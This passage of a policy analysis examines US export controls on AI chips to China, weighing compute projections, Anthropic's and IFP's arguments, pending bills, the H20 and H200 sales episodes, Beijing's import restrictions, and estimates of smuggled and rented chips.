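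Supporters of closing the remaining channels argue that AI capability depends on compute and that China can't make enough chips to meet its own demand, so every imported chip adds to the country's total. They conclude that blocking these imports keeps Chinese developers further behind, and that a longer lead over them has strategic value.

### Why an imported chip might not displace a domestic one

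Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, attributes most past gains in AI capability to the use of more compute. It argues that the developer with more compute also tends to discover more efficiency improvements, because finding them takes experiments that need chips. This is its reply to the common objection that a shortage pushes Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. Anthropic's argument has some support from engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, who told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by the Hindustan Times, that shortages had repeatedly slowed their research in the past year. Researchers have measured many times how performance rises with training compute, but it is much less certain how many months a given shortfall in chips sets a country back.

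The evidence on Chinese production is better, though it consists largely of forecasts. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) forecast that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much computing power in 2026 as American companies. IFP's sources mostly estimated Chinese production from factory capacity, without direct evidence of finished chips. The Huawei chips that analysts had taken apart by the time of the paper contained processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

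The claim that imports add to supply follows from that bottleneck. If Huawei's factories and memory suppliers are already at their limit, Huawei sells every chip it makes whether or not China imports others, so 100,000 imported chips mean 100,000 more chips in China. An Nvidia chip sold to Alibaba could displace a Huawei sale only if Huawei were able to make more chips to meet demand. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) adds that Beijing can guarantee demand for Huawei's chips by telling state bodies to buy domestic chips and restricting foreign ones in critical infrastructure.

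This argument is convincing over a year or two, because new factories take longer than that to build. It is weaker over five years, because revenue from current orders could fund new factories and current users could help fix Huawei's software. IFP concedes in a note that a complete American ban might lead Beijing to send more Huawei chips to expert developers such as DeepSeek, and that this would speed up improvements to the software. It replies that those developers are already helping Huawei, by choice or under pressure, and that better software is of little use without more chips.

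David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable American controls on any of them (Feith 2026, *AI and the American Dream*). This is good evidence that China would try to develop its own chips whatever the United States did, but it doesn't show that controls have no effect on the pace of that effort.

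IFP also assumed that Chinese companies would be free to buy American chips. It thought any Chinese ban would probably be short-lived or narrow, and it expected strong demand for the H200. Beijing's resistance to H200 purchases in early 2026 makes the assumption that companies would be free to buy look doubtful.

### IFP's projections

IFP's October 2025 report examined the B30A, a chip Nvidia was planning for China with half the performance of its flagship B300 at about half the price. Developers link thousands of chips together, so halving each chip's performance matters little if they can buy twice as many. IFP estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20 percent more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s.

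IFP expected American companies to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026 and assumed that three-quarters of whatever didn't go to China would stay in the United States. Without exports or smuggling to China, the United States would therefore gain 5.17 million. IFP put Chinese production at 167,000, so the United States would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China.

IFP then varied how many chips China gets and whether manufacturers can make extra chips to supply China. If manufacturers can't, each chip for China is one fewer for everyone else.

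| American chips going to China in 2026 | US advantage if output can expand | US advantage if output is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 times | 31 times |
| Smuggled chips only, 4% of American output | 11.7 times | 11.2 times |
| Nvidia sells China 26% of its planned output | 4.0 times | 3.3 times |
| Nvidia sells China 45% of its planned output | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| All American chipmakers sell on a large scale | 1.6 times | China leads by 1.1 times |

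Assuming that smugglers take four percent of American output cuts the American advantage by almost two-thirds. That share is 276,000 B300-equivalents, more than IFP expected China to make itself. IFP based the four percent on another think tank's estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, and assumed that they would take the same share of a larger output in 2026. Feith cites estimates for all smuggling through 2025 that range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Because the amount of smuggling is so uncertain, 31 is better read as an upper limit that assumes nobody evades the ban than as a forecast.

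Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B300, can calculate with 4-bit numbers (FP4), while the older H200 can't go below 8 bits (FP8). Shorter numbers make calculations faster but less precise, and a B300 performs three times as many operations per second in FP4 as in FP8. When IFP wrote its December report on the H200, it knew of no leading developer that had trained a large model in a way that gained this speed.

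IFP estimated that with no exports or smuggling, the American advantage in new compute would be 21 times if everyone works in FP8 and 49 times if American companies make full use of FP4. IFP treated about 70 percent of new American compute as able to use FP4. Counting that share as three times faster than in FP8 raises the American total by a factor of 2.4 (0.7 × 3 + 0.3) and the advantage from 21 to about 50 times, which roughly accounts for the difference.

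Unlimited H200 sales would shrink the advantage to between 1.3 and 4.0 times in FP8, or between 2.1 and 6.7 times in FP4, depending on how much China bought. (The report's summary gives 1.2 as the lowest value.) IFP assumed that China would spend as much as in the B30A scenarios, apart from smaller subsidies, but get only 70 percent as much FP8 computing power for the money. It also assumed that some Blackwell smuggling would continue, since those chips would still be banned.

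All these ratios describe chips made in a single year, so the gap in what developers already have is much smaller. IFP itself cited an estimate in 2025 that the United States had about five times China's capacity in AI supercomputers. The ratios also count only the chips that China buys or smuggles, so they leave out Nvidia chips that a Malaysian data centre rents to ByteDance. Before the November 2026 rule, Chinese developers therefore had more compute than the projections suggest. Supporters of the rule can fairly say that a sales ban without limits on renting would never have produced the larger ratios.

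IFP also argues that when output is fixed, making H200s for China can mean making fewer chips for American customers, because the H200 needs much of the same scarce memory and packaging capacity as Blackwell chips. On the same grounds, the USCC recommended in its November 2026 report that the United States block any chip export to China that would divert manufacturing or AI capacity from the United States. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, the commission also found that China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, and that export controls are the main reason for the remaining gap in computing power.

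### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic expects AI to be powerful enough by 2028 to transform the economy and the balance of military power. In both of its scenarios for that year, China still makes too few advanced chips, but American policy differs.

In the first scenario, the United States has closed the routes through smuggling, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment, and has curbed distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When an American developer releases a model in 2028 that is a large step forward, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. American AI spreads through the world economy, which draws more allies to the United States and gives it more leverage over Beijing.

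In the second scenario, Washington leaves the remaining channels open or loosens the rules. Chinese models are only a few months behind American models, and the Chinese state deploys them faster than Western governments and companies do. Chinese companies serve their home market partly with American chips, which frees older domestic chips for export. Huawei and Alibaba then fill data centres in poorer countries with hardware and models that are cheaper and good enough.

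Anthropic gives several reasons why the lead would matter. A country that gets a model like Claude Mythos Preview first can find and exploit weaknesses in other countries' software before they have comparable tools for defence. It could also negotiate with Beijing on AI safety from a stronger position. Closely matched developers have more reason to skip safety tests, though a lead reduces that incentive only if those ahead use the time for caution. These are judgements about how governments and companies would behave, which chip counts cannot confirm.

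The paper says only that a lead of 12 to 24 months "may be possible", and doesn't derive the figure. It can be checked roughly by assuming that leading developers' compute grows fourfold each year, and that a Chinese developer reaches a given level of capability once it has the compute an American one needed for it. An American compute advantage of R times then gives a lead of ln R / ln 4 years, so a 12-month lead requires a fourfold advantage and a 24-month lead a sixteenfold one. IFP's estimate for a ban with smuggling is an 11.7-fold advantage, which gives a lead of about 21 months, so Anthropic's range is at least consistent with IFP's ratios.

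By the same calculation, the fivefold advantage of 2025 gives a lead of about 14 months, but Anthropic described the actual lead in May 2026 only as "at least several months". Anthropic would attribute any shortfall to renting, smuggling and distillation, which it says let Chinese developers stay closer than their own chips would allow. Alternatively, compute may matter less than the calculation assumes, or national totals may be a poor guide to what a single lab can use. Closing the channels should widen the gap considerably if Anthropic is right, but would achieve less than it expects if compute matters less than assumed.

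Anthropic also has money at stake. It competes with Chinese developers whose models are cheaper and often free to download, and limits on their chips and on distillation would weaken those rivals. It also trains on Google's and Amazon's chips, which compete with Nvidia's for some of the same manufacturing capacity, so Nvidia's sales to China can tighten Anthropic's supply. The paper suggests that Chinese officials who call the controls futile are probably trying to influence American policy. Anthropic's claims warrant the same skepticism, especially the 12-to-24-month estimate, which rests on its own judgement. The figures on Chinese chip production warrant the least, because other analysts have estimated them independently.

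### The bills before Congress

The November rule covered much of the renting, but BIS could withdraw it as quickly as it issued it, so supporters want the limits written into law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, and that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed. Both chambers still had to pass the package, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

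| Bill | Main purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; limit remote access abroad | Cleared for the final defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips | Cleared for the final defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Bring allied sellers of chipmaking equipment under similar controls | Cleared for the final defence bill |
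| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department license remote access itself | Passed the House 369–22 in January; not passed by the Senate |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Identify foreign developers that copy American models and warn the models' owners | Before the Senate in June; not among the three cleared bills |

The projections were a year old by then, and the bills had been stalled for most of that time. The scandal over Jensen Huang and Megaspeed and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections probably did more than the projections to get the bills moving. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scandal led both parties to push for stricter controls. A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied successfully against a bill that would have given American customers priority in buying its chips.

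As introduced in the House, the AI Overwatch Act would make the Commerce Department tell Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip licences. Congress could then block a licence with a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The president could veto the resolution, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. It is unclear whether the final version keeps this procedure. Its ban on Blackwell-class chips would apparently leave the H200 under case-by-case review, even though IFP's December projections are about that chip. The White House added provisions on foreign data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

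Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Shortly before Scott gave his approval, Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its own software, which can report chip locations for government audits. This weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, although it is easier to track chips held by a willing customer than chips held by a smuggler.

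Feith calls chipmaking equipment perhaps the most important issue of all, because finished chips give China computing power today while the machines let it make chips for years. The Netherlands already stops ASML from selling China its most advanced lithography machines, the extreme ultraviolet models, and the best of its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) models. The MATCH Act would restrict most of the remaining DUV machines. IFP had recommended a similar restriction because some models still on sale can make processors good enough for AI.

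Under the US bill to restrict China's access to chipmaking tools, Washington would first negotiate with its allies for 150 days, with a possible 90-day extension. If the talks failed and further delay would seriously harm national security, the Commerce Department would then have to impose the restrictions on foreign suppliers itself (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The Dutch foreign minister said in November that his government was trying to stop the bill.

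Servicing may matter as much as new sales. According to an estimate in Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, Chinese factories already have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Negotiators softened the bill on servicing, so suppliers would need American permission to service restricted machines rather than face an outright ban.

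The bill would also have drawbacks outside AI. According to the same article, China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and couldn't expand that production without new DUV machines. ASML's finance chief has argued that the restrictions would speed up China's work on competing machines. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China, so its warnings deserve the same caution as Anthropic's.

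**Renting and distillation.** The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require a licence for renting out computing power, which would settle the doubts about BIS's power over such rentals. Anthropic says Chinese labs use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect a model's answers in bulk, and it wants Congress to make clear that what it calls "distillation attacks" are illegal. It also wants the government to help American developers share technical evidence about them. It argues that tighter chip controls would help too, because training on the collected answers still takes a fair amount of compute.

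**Enforcement.** These measures would add to the work of BIS, which Feith already considers too slow. He told the Senate that additions to the Entity List in 2026 were on track to be the fewest in a decade, even as evidence of smuggling grew. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025) had already asked Congress to consider merging BIS, the Treasury's sanctions office and part of the State Department into one agency.

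## The case for selling chips, and what happened when the rules were eased

Critics of strict chip controls mostly accept that a shortage slows Chinese developers down. They worry more that, in the long run, Chinese models will run on Chinese chips, and that American companies will earn nothing from those models and Washington will have no influence over them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued this for years. David Sacks made much the same case as President Trump's AI adviser in 2025.

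### The dependence argument

One argument for selling chips is that it keeps developers working with Nvidia's software. A developer that uses Nvidia's chips writes its programs for CUDA and hires engineers who know CUDA, and the faults those engineers find help Nvidia improve it for everyone else. If the developer switches to Huawei's chips, the same work improves Huawei's software and makes switching a little easier for the next developer. Selling H200s to Alibaba would therefore earn Nvidia money and give Alibaba's engineers less reason to work on Huawei's tools.

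One argument for selling chips is that a ban gives Huawei customers it could not have won from Nvidia. Shay Boloor, an investment strategist cited by Sen in *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens*, thinks the curbs could give Chinese suppliers a larger captive market. In a New York Times report carried by The Business Times, Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research in Beijing, said the controls were "forcing China to build an alternative stack". Even RAND, which considers the controls important for slowing Chinese AI, expected them to strengthen parts of China's chip industry.

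Huang adds that the United States loses influence when Chinese developers leave American hardware. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). But American leverage over a dependent customer comes largely from the threat to cut it off, and a customer that takes the threat seriously will look for another supplier. Washington had already cut off H20 sales to China once, in April 2025.

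The argument about money is weaker still, at least for now. Supporters of sales say Chinese revenue pays for American research, and the sums are large. ByteDance alone planned to spend about 100 billion yuan ($14.3 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2026 if both governments allowed it, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November 2026 rule on renting could cut Nvidia's 2027 data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion. Nvidia replied that its backlog of orders was so large that the rule would not affect its total revenue. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports both statements. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes to someone else, Chinese sales add little to its research budget, though they would matter more if demand slumped.

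Nvidia stands to gain from access to the Chinese market and has lobbied hard for it, at one point seeking permission to sell Blackwell chips there. That is a reason to check Huang's claims, but RAND and Counterpoint, which don't sell chips, agree with part of what he says.

By December 2025 American officials seem to have accepted a version of this argument. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, they concluded that selling H200s could slow China's push for chip independence, while continuing to ban newer chips protected the American lead. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, said in January that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The plan could work only if Chinese companies were free to buy the chips.

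### The H20 in 2025

The H20 was attractive in China despite its slow processor because it ran Nvidia's CUDA software and had faster memory than Huawei's Ascend 910C. The H20's memory could deliver 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.2 for the 910C, according to Tom's Hardware's *The tale of Nvidia's HGX H20*.

After Washington agreed in July 2025 to license the H20, Nvidia promised Chinese customers about 700,000 of the chips. Within weeks, Beijing told companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, citing security concerns. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reported that Nvidia halted production and that finished parts sat unused at Amkor, the American company that was to package them.

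The security concerns may have been sincere, since American officials had reportedly been putting trackers in AI hardware bound for China. But Beijing had another reason to refuse. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told CNBC that July that the idea was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, which made the purchases very awkward for Chinese officials to approve.

The H20 is a poor test of the dependence argument because it was weak for training and was on offer for only a few weeks before Beijing intervened. Companies that might have stayed with Nvidia for a better chip had little reason to oppose their own government over the H20.

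### The H200 in 2026

By the end of December 2025, Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s, which are about six times as powerful as the H20, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Nvidia planned to charge around $27,000 per chip, which would make an eight-chip module about 15 percent cheaper than on the grey market, according to ServerNews. Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported that Nvidia hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 chips by then, but one of the article's unnamed sources said the whole plan depended on government approval.

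BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000 chips to China, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, published the licence records on 19 November 2026. They cover Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X from December 2025 to May 2026. They include 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", as EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes, so the totals don't show how many chips China received.

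China received very few chips for most of the year. By May about ten companies had American clearance, but none had received any chips. In July Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. The first sizeable deliveries to be reported came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent got 10,000 H200s each, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026). American licences allowed each company up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted most of those kept outside the mainland, as explained in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

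| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Companies asked BIS for permission to sell, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved in the same months | more than 879,000 |
| Beijing might approve in total, as reported in July 2026 | fewer than 200,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, as reported in early November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Several large internet companies received, by early November 2026 | about 10,000 each |

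The figures for Beijing's approvals, the Hong Kong stock and the deliveries come from unnamed sources, most of them in a Reuters report that CNA published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter for the Hong Kong stock. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so chips legally exported there have already cleared American export controls. The chips in Hong Kong were waiting for Beijing's import approval.

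Nvidia's accounts are an independent check on the scale. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 H200s, or a tenth of what BIS had approved. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the total includes other Hopper products, so the number of H200s could be lower. At the same price, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would cost about $16 billion, so Nvidia had presumably not yet recorded most of them as sales.

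Demand persisted in the meantime. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. Colette Kress, who was running the company after Huang's resignation the week before, gave no reason. The scandal over Huang and Megaspeed, the new American rule or the unsold stock in Hong Kong could explain the decision. Jacob Feldgoise, the Georgetown analyst, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused delivery even before the halt, so Beijing had already kept the trade small. Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November, and by early December there was no report that shipments had resumed.

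The episode also exposed a risk often left out of the case for sales, that chips will go to buyers with ties to the Chinese military. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, which together account for 272,000 of the approved chips (31 percent), are all on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes have such ties. Being on the list does not prove that a company would use its chips for military work. The more worrying case is a university with close ties to the People's Liberation Army that bought H200s in October while on an American export blacklist, according to a Reuters report cited in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Nvidia says the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

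### Why Beijing turns away chips its developers want

The Chinese government also appears to believe Huang's argument that Nvidia's chips keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. If he is right, a government that wants independence should keep most of those chips out. Sacks said in December 2025 that China seemed to be rejecting the H200 for that reason.

A developer and its government value the same chip differently. An H200 helps Tencent finish its next model sooner, and Tencent keeps most of that benefit. If Tencent buys Huawei chips instead, much of the benefit goes to others, because Huawei learns from the order and every later customer gets better software. Each developer would therefore prefer that the others switch. A government that cares about the whole industry can overrule them all at once. China's government can do this because it controls customs and can pressure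 companies that depend on its goodwill.

The American record makes this easier to justify. Jordamøn (2026) argues in the newsletter essay *Two Can Play at That Game* that Washington taught Chinese planners over three years that it could revoke, restore and again revoke access faster than any supply chain could adjust. The essay is one-sided, but the H20 did go through a full cycle like this within 2025.

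A complete ban, though, would set back the same companies Beijing hopes will catch up with the American labs. Officials first considered making companies buy domestic chips in a set ratio to H200s. By July 2026 they had moved towards rationing. The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference. Goel, in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*, likewise attributes the August deliveries to Beijing's wish to let leading developers keep training cutting-edge models.

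This is a sensible compromise from Beijing's point of view. Domestic chips are better suited to inference than to training, and inference takes up a growing share of all computing, so reserving that work for domestic chips gives Huawei and its Chinese rivals large orders. Limited batches of H200s keep the training of flagship models from stalling.

The rest of the H200s were subject to conflicting rules. Jordamøn writes that the American licences required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told companies to use Nvidia chips only in their operations abroad. Using them in Hong Kong may have seemed a way to comply with both, because Hong Kong counts as part of China under American law but is outside the mainland's customs border. Chinese regulators said companies could use H200s there, but Hong Kong has little spare power or data-centre space, which probably helps explain why so many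 chips ended up in storage.

Chinese developers still want American hardware, which supports Huang's side of the argument. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the American limits, at a combined list price above $35 billion. Beijing may not let all of those cards in.

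### Would China have switched anyway?

The two episodes show that easing the rules in 2025 and 2026 did not bring Chinese developers back to Nvidia. They don't settle whether China would be building its own chips at this pace if the United States had never imposed controls, although the dates offer a little evidence.

| Year | Chinese programmes | American controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | First national chip fund, about 139 billion yuan | |
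| 2015 | Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that includes chips | |
| 2017 | Plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 | |
| 2018 | | Early controls on chipmaking equipment |
| 2019 | Second national chip fund, about 204 billion yuan | Huawei goes on the Entity List |
| 2022 | | Controls on AI chips |
| 2024 | Third national chip fund, 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion) | Controls on high-bandwidth memory |

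China began funding chip independence eight years before the United States restricted AI chips, so the controls can't have created that ambition, though they may well have intensified it. China's third chip fund, from 2024, is about as large as the first two together, and President Xi Jinping called for an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software in April 2025, RAND reports. But ChatGPT's success and the rising cost of factories could also explain the larger fund.

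The controls probably had a clearer effect on the buyers. Before 2022 the Chinese state spent heavily on domestic chips for years, but the big internet companies kept buying Nvidia's because they were better and anyone could order them. After 2022 the companies could no longer count on getting Nvidia's next generation of chips. Huang's argument is strongest here, because subsidies can fund factories but are much less effective at getting engineers at ByteDance to give up tools that work.

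Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market appears to have collapsed in 2026, the year Washington loosened its rules. Nvidia still had 55 percent of the market in 2025, according to Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. In August 2026, the research firm TrendForce projected in *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) that domestic products would take nearly 90 percent of the high-end market that year. The two firms may define the market differently, and presumably neither figure includes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Still, Beijing's import restrictions explain the apparent drop better than American controls do.

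The effect of "the controls" on Chinese chipmakers is also hard to judge because the term covers measures that work in opposite directions. A ban on Nvidia sales sends customers to Huawei, while limits on chipmaking machines, memory and access to foreign factories reduce what Huawei can deliver. TSMC made many of Huawei's chips until Washington tightened the rules, and Huawei now depends on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, whose chips have more defects and use more power. Dan Kim of the research firm TechInsights, a Commerce Department official under President Biden, told the New York Times that the controls had both constrained Chinese production and pushed Chinese companies to innovate. Huang's objection applies to the ban on sales, so a government could accept it and still restrict chipmaking machines, which is more or less what Washington did in early 2026.

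Comparing companies hit by a measure with similar companies it spared gives better evidence than comparing dates. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, examines American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. These suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including those the controls did not target. The researchers found no evidence that the suppliers replaced the lost business at home or in friendly countries. Together, the suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value, and their profitability, employment and bank borrowing fell.

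This supports Huang on the cost to American companies, and it suggests that controls break more commercial ties than the law requires. It is less useful for judging substitution. The study compares affected American suppliers with unaffected ones, so it can't show how good the Chinese replacements were or whether China as a whole ended up with more computing power. It also covers many industries, and most of its suppliers sold things that are easier to replace than an H100. And if every Chinese AI company faced the same controls from October 2022, there is no unaffected group to compare them with.

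The H20 and H200 episodes have a similar limit, because they show only what happens when Washington eases controls after Beijing has already decided to build its own supply. Huang could fairly reply that Beijing would have had less reason to decide that if chips had been sold freely from 2022, and no evidence from 2026 can prove him wrong. The evidence does undermine the narrower claim behind the 2025 and 2026 policy, that Washington could slow Chinese substitution simply by allowing sales again. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai expects the chances of that to get worse with time, because as Chinese chips improve, officials may not want to disrupt the move away from American technology.

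### What easing is worth to a developer

A Chinese developer that postponed a large training run in December 2025, when Trump said he would allow H200 sales, would have waited about eight months for the first batches to arrive. If it was among the companies that received chips, it got 10,000. On the assumptions used earlier for the H100, a training run of 10^26 operations would take nearly ten months on that many chips. They would usefully supplement the developer's rented and older chips, but they are a poor basis for a plan to match the largest American runs. Nvidia stopped shipping three months after those deliveries.

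The large companies tried to speed things up. When the Commerce Department drafted its conditions for H200 sales in early 2026, Nvidia passed them to Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested edits. Nvidia's top lawyer then presented the Chinese companies' views to American officials. This account comes from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary of the lawyer's testimony in December 2026. The department says consulting applicants on conditions is normal practice. A start-up like Moonshot is unlikely to have that kind of access. Even for Alibaba, helping with the American terms couldn't get the chips past Chinese customs, where each purchase needs separate approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency.

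A third easing looked unlikely in early December 2026. Congress was preparing to put tighter limits into law, and the US-China trade truce was due to expire on 10 January. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University expected Huang's return to change little in Beijing's thinking unless Washington changed the restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *China warns Nvidia’s Jensen Huang comeback doesn’t end ‘malicious’ risks from US*. Even new American licences might not bring many chips into China. An academic who advises the Chinese government on AI told the newspaper, on condition of anonymity, that he would rather see the curbs as "a window period to grow ourselves". Officials who share his view would have little reason to let 600,000 H200s in from Hong Kong.

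## Where Chinese developers get their computing power

Most of the approved H200s are still in Hong Kong, so Chinese developers rely on Nvidia chips they bought before the rules tightened, chips made in China, smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. Neither government publishes a breakdown, and the developers rarely discuss their hardware, so analysts work from company accounts, court cases, trade figures and press reports. Their totals for 2026 differ by more than a million H100-equivalents (H100e), but the main estimates all put rented chips, which the November 2026 rule targets, at about a million H100e.

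### Counting the chips

Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (ChinaTalk, April 2026) counts each source separately and estimates that China had access to a total of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. That is roughly 14 percent of the about 20 million H100e that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide.

A companion ChinaTalk article instead calculated how many chips Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two writers compared notes only after they had finished, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because halving the assumed utilisation in a workload-based count doubles the number of chips. Zakaria was confident only that the total was right within an order of magnitude.

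He trusted his figure for legal imports most, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and report their sales. He estimated these imports at just over 460,000 H100e. Nearly half of that comes from about 1.5 million H20s, and a quarter from the H800s that Nvidia sold before October 2023. The total understates how useful the H20s are for serving users, because each counts as only 0.15 H100e but is arguably better than an H100 at that task.

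Legal imports grew little in 2026. American officials said in July that the number of Nvidia processors shipped to China since the H200's clearance had been "trivial", according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push* (2026). Imports rose in the following quarter, but to at most about 89,000 H200s. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would add more compute than all the legal imports in Zakaria's count.

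Smuggling is much harder to measure. A smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so analysts can count chips at either point. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation that collects data on AI hardware, estimated smuggling both ways in *Diversion and resale* (2026).

For the first count, Epoch added up the chips in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. These cases cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that compute. One involves Supermicro employees whom American prosecutors accuse of diverting servers, and the other involves the cloud firm Megaspeed. Epoch then reduced the total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. For the second count, it multiplied the number of grey-market vendors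 in China by the number of chips each one sells, and added an allowance for buyers who don't use vendors.

The first method gives a median of 530,000 H100e through 2025 and the second gives 700,000. Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Much of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. Epoch assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of diverted compute has been detected, with a median of 25 percent. Before any deductions, the 282,000 H100e in known cases would imply a total of about 350,000 if 80 percent was detected, or 2.8 million if 10 percent was. Epoch based its median partly on evidence from tax evasion and corporate fraud because nobody has measured the detection rate for chips.

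Zakaria's median for the same two years was 452,000 H100e. It differs from Epoch's mostly because Epoch assumed that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. The two estimates aren't fully independent, since both draw on an earlier one by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, Fernholz attributes a figure of two million smuggled chips to Epoch. That doesn't fit Epoch's April report, which gives a median of 466,000 chips and an upper bound of about 1.1 million.

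China had roughly 700,000 H100e of domestic chips at the end of 2025. This estimate comes from subtracting Zakaria's estimate of legal imports from a total of about 1.2 million H100e for legal imports and domestic chips combined. The total is inferred from Epoch's known cases, which come to almost 300,000 H100e, or about a quarter of that total. According to The Business Times, Chinese technology executives told Bloomberg Intelligence in June 2026 that 30 percent of their AI chip budget went to domestic chips, and they expected 46 percent over the next year. Domestic production is still small compared with Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

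Rental contracts are private, so analysts have to estimate remote access indirectly. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts chips that went to China, to companies without a cloud business and to American frontier labs. That leaves about 9 million H100e available to rent commercially, which is the most that Chinese tenants could be using. Estimating how much they actually use requires other evidence.

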